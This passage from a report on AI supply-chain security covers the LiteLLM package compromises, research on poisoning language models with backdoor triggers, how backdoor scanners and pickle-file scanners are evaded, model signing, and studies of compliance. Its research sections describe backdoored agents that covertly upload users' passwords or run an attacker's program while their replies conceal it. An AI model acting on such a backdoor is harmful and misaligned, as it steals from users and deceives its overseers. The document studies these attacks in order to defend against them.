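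A company that had pinned Trivy's companion tool by version tag would still have received the malicious code on 19 March, because the attackers had moved the tags to point to it. Dholakia and Jaff therefore planned to pin by hash, so that the build stops if anyone has changed the contents.

Pinning a version also preserves its flaws. After the March attack, LiteLLM advised users to stay on version 1.82.6 or earlier until it had verified a newer one. In April, LiteLLM disclosed that versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 contained a SQL injection flaw, the same type that CodeWall's agent found in McKinsey's Lilli. A user who stayed pinned to 1.82.6 avoided the malware but remained exposed to SQL injection. Someone has to be responsible for keeping the list of pins up to date.

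A waiting period delays each new version for a few days in case someone finds a problem with it. If LiteLLM had waited seven days before accepting new versions of its tools, the Trivy release of 19 March could not have entered its pipeline before 26 March, two days after the attack. A one-day wait would have been enough to protect LiteLLM's own users.

Waiting to install new versions has two drawbacks. Someone still has to install or inspect each version early, and the March compromise was discovered because a developer's computer crashed. Waiting also delays urgent fixes, and attackers can study a published fix to learn how to exploit everyone who hasn't installed it. LiteLLM later responded to this second problem with a private registry, which gives organisations fixes for the worst vulnerabilities before releasing them publicly. A company with a waiting period needs an exception for urgent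 fixes and a named person who can approve it.

LiteLLM also began signing its Docker images and, on one registry, prevented their version tags from being changed after publication. But the malicious files in March were Python packages, which image signatures do not cover. For people who installed the Python packages, the relevant protection was Trusted Publishing.

### The October release

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) is the company's account of the second attack. Published on 23 October, two days after the attack, it corrects several of LiteLLM's earlier updates.

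On 27 May, somebody at LiteLLM committed a configuration file to a public repository. It contained the master key to the company's installation of LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental tool with which AI agents write code and propose changes. The company noticed quickly, overwrote the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but it never revoked the master key, which still worked for anyone who had a copy of the original file.

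On 10 October, 136 days later, an attacker used it. The platform held a GitHub token, which the agents needed to propose their changes. An account that could only propose changes would have been enough, but LiteLLM had given the platform a token belonging to the owner of its GitHub organisation. GitHub normally requires owners to confirm their identity again before sensitive actions, but not when someone uses this kind of token.

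The attacker now controlled every repository. They added code to side branches to make the automated builds reveal their stored secrets, and so obtained two more engineers' tokens. LiteLLM had deleted about 6,000 old branches in March to make such abuse harder, but an owner can create new ones. The attacker also searched other internal systems, mainly for keys to AI models.

Next, they tried to make the release repository take its code from a malicious repository of their own. They submitted the change as an ordinary proposal, but the strict approval rules blocked it, so they used the owner's token to switch the rules off.

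LiteLLM also normally requires a special account, tied to a physical device in its office, to approve any release an authorised engineer starts. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed this rule to get bug fixes out faster, allowing any two engineers to start and approve a release. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Jensen and Wang acknowledge that anyone with an owner's token could have removed the rule anyway, and think the attacker used two identities to attract less attention.

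The pipeline published version 1.107.0 at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October (4:40 a.m. in California), and LiteLLM noticed shortly before 13:00 UTC. The package was no longer available from PyPI by 13:23 UTC. This time, the official Docker images were also malicious, and they stayed up for almost another hour while colleagues woke the people with access to the image registry. Cornelißen reports that the tags "latest" and "main-stable" both pointed to the malicious images, so users who had chosen "main-stable" out of caution also got the malware.

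*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the malicious version. If people were still downloading LiteLLM at the March rate, they fetched it about 230,000 times while that version was on PyPI, so roughly one download in five was malicious. Most of the other users had presumably pinned an earlier version. The number of victims also differs from the number of downloads, since one company's automated builds may fetch the same package hundreds of times a day.

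About four and a half hours after the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models the stolen Amazon cloud credentials could access. Wiz recognised this as LLMjacking, in which thieves run models on someone else's account and leave the owner with the bill. By 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach. Australian police have charged two men alleged to belong to TeamPCP, the group linked to the March attack, but the October attacker remains unidentified.

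### Why the March repairs did not hold

On 30 October, LiteLLM followed its root-cause analysis with a post, *What we are changing after October 21*, on why the hardening after March had not prevented the second attack. The sequence of events in Jensen and Wang's account shows how the attacker got past each repair:

| Repair after March | What happened in October |
|---|---|
| Separate environments and repositories | The owner's token opened all the repositories |
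| Short-lived publishing credentials | The genuine pipeline requested one, and PyPI issued it |
| Pinned outside tools | The attacker came in with LiteLLM's own key |
| Version tags that can't change | 1.107.0 was a new version with a new tag |
| Signed Docker images | The pipeline signed the malicious images like any others |

LiteLLM designed the repairs to stop a malicious tool from stealing publishing passwords, and they did. They also helped somewhat in October, when the approval rules on the release repository forced the attacker to give up a less noticeable route and switch the rules off, an event that GitHub records. An automatic alert to two or three people whenever someone disables such a rule might have given LiteLLM time to react.

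In one of its first updates, LiteLLM wrote that the attacker "had to compromise multiple independent security controls". According to the later account, the controls were hardly independent, because a single token could disable them all. An approval is much harder to get around when it depends on something that the owner's account can't change. The manufacturer could keep its owner account for emergencies, with the password in a safe, and give programmers and AI agents accounts that can't change the rules.

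The simplest remedy was to revoke one key in May. Trivy's failure in March was similar, since its team also knew about an exposure but replaced only some of the credentials. After a leak, a company therefore needs to list everything the leaked file or machine could open, then try each old key to confirm that it no longer works.

LiteLLM had its software tested between the two attacks. Veria Labs examined the gateway, and a new programme paid outsiders for reporting flaws, including the SQL injection. In November, Trail of Bits completed a further round of testing with OpenAI's support, and LiteLLM announced several weeks of security fixes. Most of the flaws LiteLLM has disclosed from this work were in the software customers run, but the attacker got in through an internal experiment. A red team told to publish a fake release by any route would have had reason to search LiteLLM's public repositories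 for keys.

### What a signature proves

A user checks a signed LiteLLM image the same way the manufacturer's chatbot would check its signed system prompt. If the check succeeds, the image is identical to the one that was signed, and the signer had access to the private key. The user still doesn't know whether the signer was authorized to use the key, or what the image does when it runs.

A signature therefore protects well against someone who replaces a file on a download server without having the key. In October, however, the attacker controlled the pipeline that had the key. A customer who checked the signature on 1.107.0 would have found it valid and installed the malware.

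LiteLLM replaced its signing key on 23 October, then switched on 15 November to keyless signing, which doesn't require it to store a key. The pipeline proves its identity to receive a certificate that is valid for a few minutes, and a public log records the signature. This leaves no stored key to steal, and LiteLLM can monitor the log for unplanned releases. But an attacker who runs LiteLLM's own pipeline will still get a valid signature.

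Provenance records carry more information. Each is a statement, signed by the build service, of which source code it used, which process it ran and which file it produced. A user can then set a rule, for example to accept LiteLLM only if the official pipeline built it from the official repository. The March packages would have failed this test because the attackers made them elsewhere and could not have produced the record.

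In October, the official pipeline ran but fetched its code from the attacker's repository. If the record named only the repository that contained the release process, the package would have looked normal. If it also named the place the code came from, a strict rule would have rejected the package. The manufacturer should therefore check what a supplier's records contain before relying on them.

LiteLLM did a similar check by hand after the March attack. It downloaded the published file for each earlier release back to version 1.78.0, computed its hash and compared its contents with the matching version of the source code. This comparison could have exposed a package built from someone else's code if it had run automatically before each release, on a system that the owner's token could not access.

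### The second audit

LiteLLM announced an updated SOC 2 Type II report on 8 September, six weeks before the October attack. Nobody has accused the auditors of fabricating anything this time, so the second attack is a better test of how much protection a genuine audit provides than the first was.

If the period the report covers included June, the exposed key was valid during that period. As at McKinsey, the auditors may still have done their job properly, because an experimental tool for AI agents may have been outside their scope or sample. No auditor could have examined the relaxed release rule, which dated from the week of the attack.

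Audits are nevertheless better suited to catching the forgotten key than the causes of the March attack, which took knowledge of build pipelines to find. In May, LiteLLM had identified the keys it needed to revoke but had not revoked them all. An auditor could have found the omission without any special knowledge of AI by asking for a list of every credential marked for revocation that year and the date each stopped working.

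## Poisoned training data and malicious model files

A programmer could find the malicious code in the LiteLLM releases by opening the package. A model's weights are much harder to inspect because they are billions of numbers. Microsoft (2026) distinguishes two ways to tamper with a model. An attacker can put malware in its files that runs when somebody loads the model. Or the attacker can train the model to misbehave whenever its input contains a certain phrase, called the trigger. This second method creates a backdoor, which ordinary malware scanners don't look for.

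### The 250-document experiment

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the earlier assumption that an attacker needs to control a certain percentage of a model's training data, often put at 0.1%. The study was a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model was normally trained on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, so the largest used 260 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as the smallest.

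The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the normal amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

The researchers implanted a harmless behaviour, which was to write gibberish after the trigger. To teach it, they started each poisoned document with ordinary text, then added the trigger and several hundred random tokens. They chose gibberish partly because they could test for it without first teaching the model another task.

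They measured success by perplexity, which is low for fluent text and high for random words. Each model continued 300 test passages twice, once with the trigger and once without. If the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the text was noticeably worse. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training. With 100 documents, the attack did not work reliably at any size.

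The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's normal training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. Because the number of poisoned documents needed is nearly constant across model sizes, adding clean text gives little protection, and collecting it from more websites gives attackers more places to publish. This may be because larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the dilution. If attackers instead had to poison 0.1% of the training data, they would need about 7,000 documents of this length for the smallest model and about 155,000 for the largest, so larger training sets would give more protection.

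The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, which the manufacturer carries out itself. The team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

### Larger models, harmful behaviour and later training

The largest model in the experiment had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models. The team trained models from scratch only with a backdoor that made them produce gibberish, and did not give those models the safety training that developers normally add. In a separate test, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened that backdoor. Anthropic points out that an attacker's main difficulty is getting documents into the training set, not writing enough of them.

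*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how hard it is to poison training data through comments on public web pages. Graf and colleagues simulated the comments rather than posting them. Of the pages they sampled, 3.4% had a comment section. About 72% of the inserted comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters that developers use to remove poor material. Multiplying the three rates gives about 0.13%, so an attacker would need to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into the data. Graf and colleagues consider that feasible with automated posting. However, their comments averaged about 38 words, far shorter than Souly and colleagues' documents, so 250 of them might not be enough.

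A second follow-up, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), combined a harmful behaviour with later training. The researchers trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on partly poisoned text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents. When the trigger appeared, the agent was supposed to download and run an attacker's program. The trigger was either a rare string of symbols or a kind of file path that could occur naturally on a particular company's computers.

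With 0.1% of the training data poisoned, the largest agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts that contained such a path. With the rare string, the figure was 10.5%. The clean training did not remove the backdoor, and the poisoned models did as well as unpoisoned ones on ordinary capability tests.

This attack took far more than 250 documents, since the 0.1% rate corresponds to about 500,000. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the agent issued the command on only 1.4% of prompts. The 1.4% figure comes from a single run, and in another run with 20 times as many documents the agent issued the command less often, on 0.8% of prompts, so neither figure is precise. Hu and colleagues did not test the more effective trigger at these lower rates.

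*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) studied harmful behaviour added during fine-tuning. The fine-tuned agents did the user's work correctly but also uploaded the user's passwords and keys once the system date reached a chosen year. In 161 training runs, the agents never learned this backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, whatever the amount of clean data.

| Experiment | Implanted behaviour | Poisoned examples | Result |
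|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, training from scratch | Gibberish | 100 | No reliable backdoor |
| Souly and colleagues, training from scratch | Gibberish | 250 | Backdoor at all four model sizes |
| Hu and colleagues, training from scratch, then clean training | Running an attacker's program, rare trigger | 2,500 | Command issued on 1.4% of prompts |
| Hu and colleagues, training from scratch, then clean training | Running an attacker's program, natural trigger | About 500,000 | Command issued on 92.7% of prompts |
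| Pallakonda and colleagues, fine-tuning | Uploading passwords and keys | Fewer than 750 | No backdoor |
| Pallakonda and colleagues, fine-tuning | Uploading passwords and keys | About 1,000 or more | Often a backdoor |

The number 250 is therefore specific to a simple behaviour and should not serve as a general safety threshold. The evidence on model size is mixed. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the success rate with the natural trigger rose from 13.1% for the smallest model to 92.7% for the largest. Graf and colleagues, who implanted a preference for one company over another, found that larger models kept less of the effect after fine-tuning. The two studies differ too much to show whether poisoning would survive later training in a much larger commercial model.

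### Poison that arrives by an approved route

Suppose the manufacturer fine-tunes a model on customer emails so that it can draft replies. Anyone can write to the customer service address, including an attacker. The attacker's email travels over an encrypted connection, the company stores it on an encrypted disk, and the training program decrypts it with a valid key. Encryption controls who can read or change the email on the way, but it doesn't remove poisoned content that the attacker wrote into the email before sending it.

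A hash has the same limitation, because the company can calculate it only after the email arrives. An auditor could find the encryption, data labels and hashes all in order and still have no evidence about what the model will learn.

If engineers hash each version of a dataset and record which version trained which model, they can detect examples added after approval. A source record shows who sent each example, when it arrived and which process accepted it. If a sender later turns out to be malicious, the company can find everything from that sender, identify the affected models and retrain them without it. Neither the hashes nor the source record can detect the first poisoned email, but they make the clean-up much faster.

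Filtering can remove some poisoned documents before training, but removing enough is hard because the number needed for an attack is nearly constant. Suppose 100 poisoned documents are too few for an attack and 250 are enough, as in the gibberish experiment. If an attacker submits 1,000, a filter that catches 75% still lets 250 through. To get down to 100, it has to catch 90% of 1,000 documents, or 99% of 10,000.

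Filters also find some kinds of poison more easily than others. Hu and colleagues' more effective poisoned documents read like ordinary technical writing and had no fixed format to search for. Some developers have a model rewrite their training text. Graf and colleagues found that this removed the signal from gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims they had planted.

The manufacturer has two advantages over a developer that collects text from the whole web. Its dataset is small enough for people to read part of it, and outsiders write only the customer's side of each exchange. If the company trains the model to produce only the staff replies, with the customer's email as context, an attacker can't directly supply the answer that the model learns. The attacker would have to get employees to send the desired reply many times, or break into an employee's account.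 The company loses this protection if it trains the model on the full text of every email.

### Searching a model for hidden triggers

Even if the manufacturer's own data is clean, the model it downloads may already have a backdoor. Backdoors are hard to test for because the model behaves normally until someone uses the trigger, which the tester doesn't know. Pallakonda and colleagues ran their poisoned agents through 18 standard benchmarks, and none revealed the backdoor.

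Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner that Microsoft built for this problem. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that poisoned them:

1. The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message. It does this with 510 different settings, and the model often responds with pieces of its training data.
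2. It looks for fragments that recur in those outputs.
3. It adds each fragment to ordinary prompts and checks for signs of a trigger. For example, the model may pay unusual attention to the fragment or give a much more predictable answer.
4. It tests the ten best candidates and reports a backdoor if one of them changes the model's behaviour enough.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, a miss rate of 12%, and five of six that made a model write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true rate could be as high as about 21%. That would be too high for a public library scanning a million models, though a manufacturer checking one model could accept it.

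The 12% figure applies to backdoors like those in the test, most of which the researchers had created themselves with the same trigger. Microsoft warns that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response and can't examine models available only through an online service. A trigger that depends on the meaning of a request rather than particular words would probably be harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a method that can point to the right subject. When a backdoor responded to two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, the method identified role-play as an archaic character. None of the method's prompts set off the backdoor, so a tester would still have had to find the exact trigger.

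An attacker who knows how a backdoor test works can evade it much more often, as with defences against prompt injection. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) looked for triggers by comparing a model's weights with those of its original version, without running the suspect model. The method identified part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. Khilar then trained eight models to evade this particular test. The method identified the trigger in none of them, and their backdoors still worked every time. Khilar also cites mathematical proofs that, for some kinds of network, an attacker who constructs the weights directly can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect.

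The US intelligence research agency IARPA studied the problem for several years in its TrojAI programme. The final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), concludes that examining weights is fast but much less effective on large models, while searching for the trigger works better but takes far more computing power. According to the report, completely removing a known backdoor is an unsolved problem. A company that finds one in a downloaded model should therefore replace the model instead of trying to repair it.

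Since a scan may miss a backdoor, it makes sense to monitor what the model does as well. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that checks each action before an agent carries it out. It caught every malicious upload and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate actions. All the malicious actions were the same upload in different conversations, so this result does not show how well the monitor would catch other attacks. At the models' most predictable setting, the agents' replies never mentioned the uploads, so an employee who read only the replies would not have noticed them.

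### Model files that run code

Many models come in files that use pickle, Python's standard way of storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can call functions. An attacker can add a call that starts a program as soon as somebody loads the file. On an engineer's computer, that program could copy passwords and cloud keys, as the malicious LiteLLM packages did.

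Hugging Face, the largest public library of models, checks uploads with several scanners, including ones from JFrog and VirusTotal. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) cites a search that found 91 malicious models among about 760,000 on Hugging Face, or about one in 8,400. Another search found 14 among 12,793, or about one in 900. The difference may come from how the researchers chose the models or what their tools counted as malicious. Both figures are minimums, since a search finds only the attacks its tools can detect.

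Many scanners compare a file's instructions with a list of forbidden functions, so attackers can look for functions the list omits. *PickleBall* (2025) demonstrates this by writing to a file through a less common Python library that was not on one scanner's list. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) identifies 22 ways in which popular AI software loads pickle files, 19 of which existing scanners missed entirely. Its collection of dangerous functions got past even the best scanner 89% of the time.

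Pradhan and colleagues tested three new attacks on ten scanners, and the most successful evaded detection 63% of the time. It also got past the restricted loading mode of PyTorch, which many developers use to build and run models. This mode is on by default and is supposed to allow only safe operations. Because the researchers designed their files to escape detection, the 63% rate is a poor measure of how often scanners miss ordinary malware. It does show that a clean scan is weak evidence that a skilled attacker hasn't tampered with a file.

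Safetensors, a safer format developed by Hugging Face, removes the need to tell good instructions from bad ones because its files have no place for instructions. It stores the weights as plain numbers with a short description of their names, types and dimensions, so a program that loads the file correctly only reads data. An attacker could still exploit a flaw in the loading program, but can no longer use a normal feature of the format to run code.

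Safetensors doesn't prevent backdoors in the weights, because poisoned weights are numbers like any others. It doesn't protect the rest of the download either. Some models come with Python files that the user has to run, and nearly all come with settings and a template that formats the conversation before the model reads it. An attacker who changes the template can add instructions to every conversation without touching the weights.

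### Signed models and AI bills of materials

A model signature can reveal later changes to any file in the download. The OpenSSF Model Signing specification, from the Open Source Security Foundation, covers a model's entire folder. The signing program calculates a hash of each file, and the publisher signs the list of hashes. If somebody later replaces the weights or edits the template, the check fails. As with LiteLLM's images, a valid signature doesn't show that the contents are harmless, because a publisher can unknowingly sign a model trained on poisoned data.

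The publisher also has to sign every file that affects the model's behavior. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that publishers commonly sign only the weights or the software package, which leaves templates and settings open to change. Signing the complete bundle and checking it before use would have blocked the paper's attack, but publishers rarely do this on open model libraries.

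Large publishers have started to sign their models. NVIDIA signs all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue, according to *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026). Checking has lagged behind, however. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) notes that companies still have to set up the check themselves when their servers download a model, and without it the signature gives no protection. Fine-tuning a model, or compressing it to run on cheaper hardware, changes the files, so the publisher's signature no longer matches and the company needs to sign the new version itself.

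A software bill of materials lists a product's components, where they came from and what they depend on. When someone discovers a flaw in a library, a company can search these lists for every product that uses it. An AI bill of materials also lists models, datasets and training steps, so the company could find every chatbot it had built from a model that turned out to be poisoned.

Two standards now cover AI bills of materials (AIBOMs). One is an extension of SPDX, an international standard for software bills of materials, which Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues (2025) describe in *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild*. They checked the extension against regulations such as the EU's AI Act, six industry uses, interviews with practitioners and a case study. The other is CycloneDX, which the standards body Ecma International has adopted as ECMA-424.

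Most respondents to the 2025 Kiteworks survey could not trace their training data, so they could not have accurately completed the dataset entries in a standard-format bill of materials. A bill of materials is also only as reliable as the person or program that wrote it. It is stronger evidence if the training pipeline produces it automatically and signs it together with the model.

### A checklist for a model trained on customer emails

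The manufacturer has 40,000 customer emails with staff replies and wants to fine-tune an open model to draft answers. Its engineers could work through these steps:

1. Choose a model in safetensors format from a publisher whose identity they can confirm, and record the exact version. Reject models that need extra Python code. If the only suitable model uses pickle, convert it on an isolated machine that has no passwords and no network connection.
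2. Check the publisher's signature and make sure that it covers the template and settings. If there is no signature, calculate a hash of every file, compare the hashes with any the publisher lists, and keep them for later checks.
3. Scan the files for malware and the weights for hidden triggers. Record the scanner versions and results, and continue with the other steps even if both scans find nothing.
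4. Give each email a source record with the sender, the date and the employee who replied. Remove personal details that the model doesn't need.
5. Delete spam and near-identical messages, and limit each sender to 20 emails. An attacker would then need at least 38 senders to supply 750 examples. Free email addresses are easy to create, so give preference to customers who have placed an order.
6. Read a random sample of 300 exchanges. If 250 of the 40,000 were poisoned, the sample would contain at least one of them about 85% of the time, though the reader would still have to recognise it. Look especially for replies that contain unusual links, commands or payment details.
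7. Calculate a hash of the approved dataset and have the training program check it before it starts. Train the model to produce only the staff replies.
8. Test the original and fine-tuned models with the same questions while changing details such as the date, customer name and file path. Investigate any change in the answer that the detail doesn't explain. This can reveal a simple trigger, but it can't rule out others.
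9. Sign the complete fine-tuned model and its bill of materials, which should name the original model, the dataset version and the training software. Set the live server to refuse a model whose signature does not match.
10. Let the model write drafts only, and have an employee approve each one before it goes out. If the company later allows the model to search orders or issue refunds, monitor those actions separately from the text of its replies.
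11. Keep the previous model ready for use. Once a year, choose a sender at random and practise finding that sender's emails, removing them and retraining the model, and record how long it takes.

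## Why compliant organisations skip tests, and what US hospitals showed

The eleven steps in that checklist take staff time, and a manager whose company is already certified may see no reason to spend it. For AI systems, there is hardly any evidence on whether compliance encourages this attitude or prevents harm. There is better evidence about security in general from US hospitals, because the law requires them to protect patient data and researchers can compare the measures they adopted with their publicly known breaches.

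### Security measures and breaches at US hospitals

Angst, Block and colleagues (2017), in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, tested whether security measures help less when an organisation adopts them mainly for appearance. They call this symbolic adoption and compare it to a house with an alarm sticker on the window and no alarm. In substantive adoption, staff build the measures into their daily work.

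The researchers followed between 3,998 and 5,882 hospitals a year from 2005 to 2013, roughly 80% of US hospitals. They counted how many of ten security technologies each hospital had, including firewalls, encryption and fingerprint readers, and recorded whether it had a publicly reported data breach that year. They found 938 breaches, so about 2% of hospitals had one in an average year.

No database shows which hospitals adopt measures symbolically, so the researchers used a statistical model to sort the hospitals into two groups by how their breach risk changed over time. They then looked for characteristics that predicted a hospital's group. Hospitals in the rising-risk group tended to be smaller, older, for-profit or religious, and to belong to smaller chains. Teaching hospitals and hospitals with more advanced technology tended to be in the other group. The researchers interpreted the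 first group as symbolic adopters and the second as substantive ones.

Across all hospitals, those with more security technologies were more likely to have a breach. Among symbolic adopters, the odds of a breach grew about 6% faster per year with each additional technology. The figure for substantive adopters was about 2%, too small to distinguish from zero. By 2013, the estimated yearly risk of a breach was 38 percentage points higher for symbolic adopters. Since only 2% to 3% of all hospitals had a breach in the last years of the study, the symbolic group must have been small, probably less than a tenth of the total.

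This is weak evidence that adoption on paper doesn't protect anyone. Nobody checked how the hospitals used their technology. The model formed the two groups from the breach records, so concluding that one group had more breaches is partly circular. The difference between 6% and 2% could also easily be chance, judging by the published standard errors.

The number of breaches also depends on a debatable choice. When a hospital chain had a breach, Angst and colleagues counted one for every hospital in the chain. By their count, 515 hospitals had a breach between 2005 and 2010, compared with 234 in an earlier study that used the same databases. This counting method probably explains why the yearly total jumped from 9 to 202 in 2006 and fell to 37 the year after.

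Hospitals with better tools may discover more of their breaches, so the data don't establish that security technology causes them. The researchers cite an estimate that only one breach in ten is discovered. They also suggest that well-publicised security products may attract hackers. To check whether hospitals were buying technology in response to breaches, they compared each year's purchases with breaches in earlier and later years, but the results hardly changed. Some earlier studies had linked more security resources to fewer incidents. The hospital data still show that the number of security products an organisation owns is a poor guide to its risk.

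### What changed when hospitals attested

A second study started from an event with a known date, a US hospital's attestation under a programme called "meaningful use". By attesting, a hospital declared that it was using electronic health records to a certain standard, which included protecting the data. The Georgia Department of Community Health's *Meaningful Use*, a presentation for healthcare providers, explains that by "checking the little box" a provider states that it has analysed its security risks and corrected the weaknesses.

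Kwon and Johnson (2018), in *Meaningful Healthcare Security*, matched hospitals that had attested with similar ones that had not, and compared how their breaches changed. For example, if breaches fell from 4 to 2 per hundred hospitals in the first group and from 4 to 3 in the second, the estimated effect of attestation would be one fewer breach per hundred hospitals.

Attesting hospitals had fewer breaches by outsiders in the short term but did not improve further in the following year. Accidental breaches by staff rose at first and fell later. Attestation was not linked to malicious breaches by insiders.

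Attestation, which began with a ticked box, was therefore associated with some real improvement. One possible reason is that hospitals worked on their defences shortly before they attested and then turned to other things. The early rise in accidents may have come from staff learning new software, or from hospitals noticing mistakes they had previously missed. Attestation was part of a campaign to introduce electronic records, so its effect is hard to separate from that of the new systems. Matching also accounts only for characteristics that researchers can measure. A hospital whose director cares about security might attest early and have fewer breaches for other reasons.

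*Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (Kwon and Johnson, 2013), an earlier study of 243 hospitals, found that compliance had no effect on actual security at hospitals with mature security operations. These hospitals may already have been doing what the rules required. If so, a framework would help most where security is weakest, and an organisation with a capable security team would gain little from adopting another framework.

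### Weaknesses that remain under full compliance

In *Compliance Cautions*, Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) examined what a perfectly compliant organisation might still get wrong, which the hospital studies don't show. They went line by line through three US standards for tax data, credit card payments and the electric grid. Assuming that an organisation would follow every word and do nothing more, they found 148 weaknesses.

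Many of the problems were gaps in otherwise sensible rules. The tax standard allowed technicians to restore a backup without checking whether an attacker had tampered with it. It required an inventory of devices but didn't require anyone to check it against the devices that were supposed to be there, so an intruder's computer could be listed as legitimate. An inventory of AI models would have the same weakness if it listed whatever was running without checking what should be. The card standard covered only the part of the network that held card data, so a company could pass with no protection elsewhere.

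The researchers showed 49 of the weaknesses to four compliance experts, who confirmed 36 from experience, considered 10 plausible and rejected 3. The researchers had deliberately included most of the serious weaknesses, so the same proportion may not hold for all 148. Two of the experts worked for New York City's cybersecurity agency and could check their own network for the weaknesses, where they confirmed 17 of 20.

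The city also did more than the tax standard required. A board reviewed software changes, and an automatic system reported every new device. The experts rejected one weakness concerning the names of taxpayers' relatives because the city encrypted entire tax records in storage and in transit. The standard did not require this, so another agency could have complied and left the names readable. The study therefore shows what the standards permit, but probably exaggerates how insecure compliant organisations usually are.

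### Evidence that compliance helps

The strongest figure in favour of compliance comes from Cyber Essentials, the UK's certificate for basic protections. In the speech *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, the UK's cybersecurity minister cited insurance data showing that certified organisations were 92% less likely to make a claim.

The certificate probably doesn't account for the whole difference. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that just over 31,000 organisations held one, fewer than 1% of those eligible. An organisation that volunteers for a security certificate is likely to be more careful than average in other ways. But a difference of 92% is large, and it is clear how the measures could help, since an attacker can't exploit a flaw that an update has already fixed.

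Cyber Essentials also has two levels, which cover the same five areas. DSIT, the UK's technology department, describes the basic level as a verified self-assessment, while Cyber Essentials Plus adds independent testing of the organisation's systems. Comparing claim rates for the two levels, adjusted for the organisations' size and industry, would help show how much testing adds to self-assessment.

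*Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues, 2022) contradicts the idea that organisations generally stop once they comply. The researchers surveyed 40 security professionals in sectors such as healthcare and finance, and 37 said their organisations had gone beyond what they understood the rules to require, for example by searching their networks for hidden intruders. Only 10 of the 40 believed that compliance programmes were enough even for baseline security. Organisations often added measures after an incident, on the advice of outside experts or because an executive asked.

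The researchers recruited participants through personal contacts and recommendations, which may have favoured people who take security seriously. The study did not cover AI red teaming. A company may add protections it knows well and still leave its chatbot untested.

### How rules and audits may discourage testing

Vague wording may be one reason compliant organisations skip tests. The NIST framework lets the organisation choose the method, so a memo can count as an evaluation. Stevens and colleagues found a similar problem in the tax standard, which required a review after any "significant change" without defining the term. A busy manager could avoid the review by calling every change insignificant.

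More precise rules have a different drawback. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work for their paper *Organization Matters*. One had tested a government chatbot by writing prompts to see whether it would repeat any of the 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms on a list. Such a test is easy to specify and document, but it would not reveal whether an attacker could use a planted PDF to extract a customer contract. An engineer at an online retailer said the company was content to be the second least compliant in its industry, because regulators would then leave it alone.

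Audits that accept documents as evidence may have a similar effect. All four experts in the 2020 study had seen auditors use standards as line-by-line checklists. New York's compliance team and several technicians spent about four months preparing for one inspection. They could not spend that time testing the city's systems by attacking them, although some of the preparation presumably fixed real problems.

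A certificate may also make people worry less. No study has tested this directly for AI frameworks, but *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports a comparable survey of 53 people on how safe they felt loading a model file. When the file was loaded with one method, 44 worried that it might run malicious code, but only 8 did with an alternative presented as more secure, and 4 of those 8 were cybersecurity specialists. Some of that relief may have been justified, but such protections can fail, as PyTorch's restricted loading mode did. A manager who sees a SOC 2 report may feel the same relief about a chatbot that the auditors never examined.

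### Skills, cost and responsibility

Many organisations have nobody who can run the tests. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. It found that awareness of responsible AI had grown and the work had become more professional, but practitioners still lacked training and support from their organisations. The review covers fairness and transparency as well as security, so it does not show how many companies lack red teamers.

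Experience in building models may not be enough to make people concerned about attacks on them. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 12 professionals in which those with a background in security were more concerned about attacks on AI, while a background in machine learning showed no statistically significant link. The contrast is fragile because the sample is small and the two results fall just either side of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.035 for an education in security and p = 0.056 for one in machine learning).

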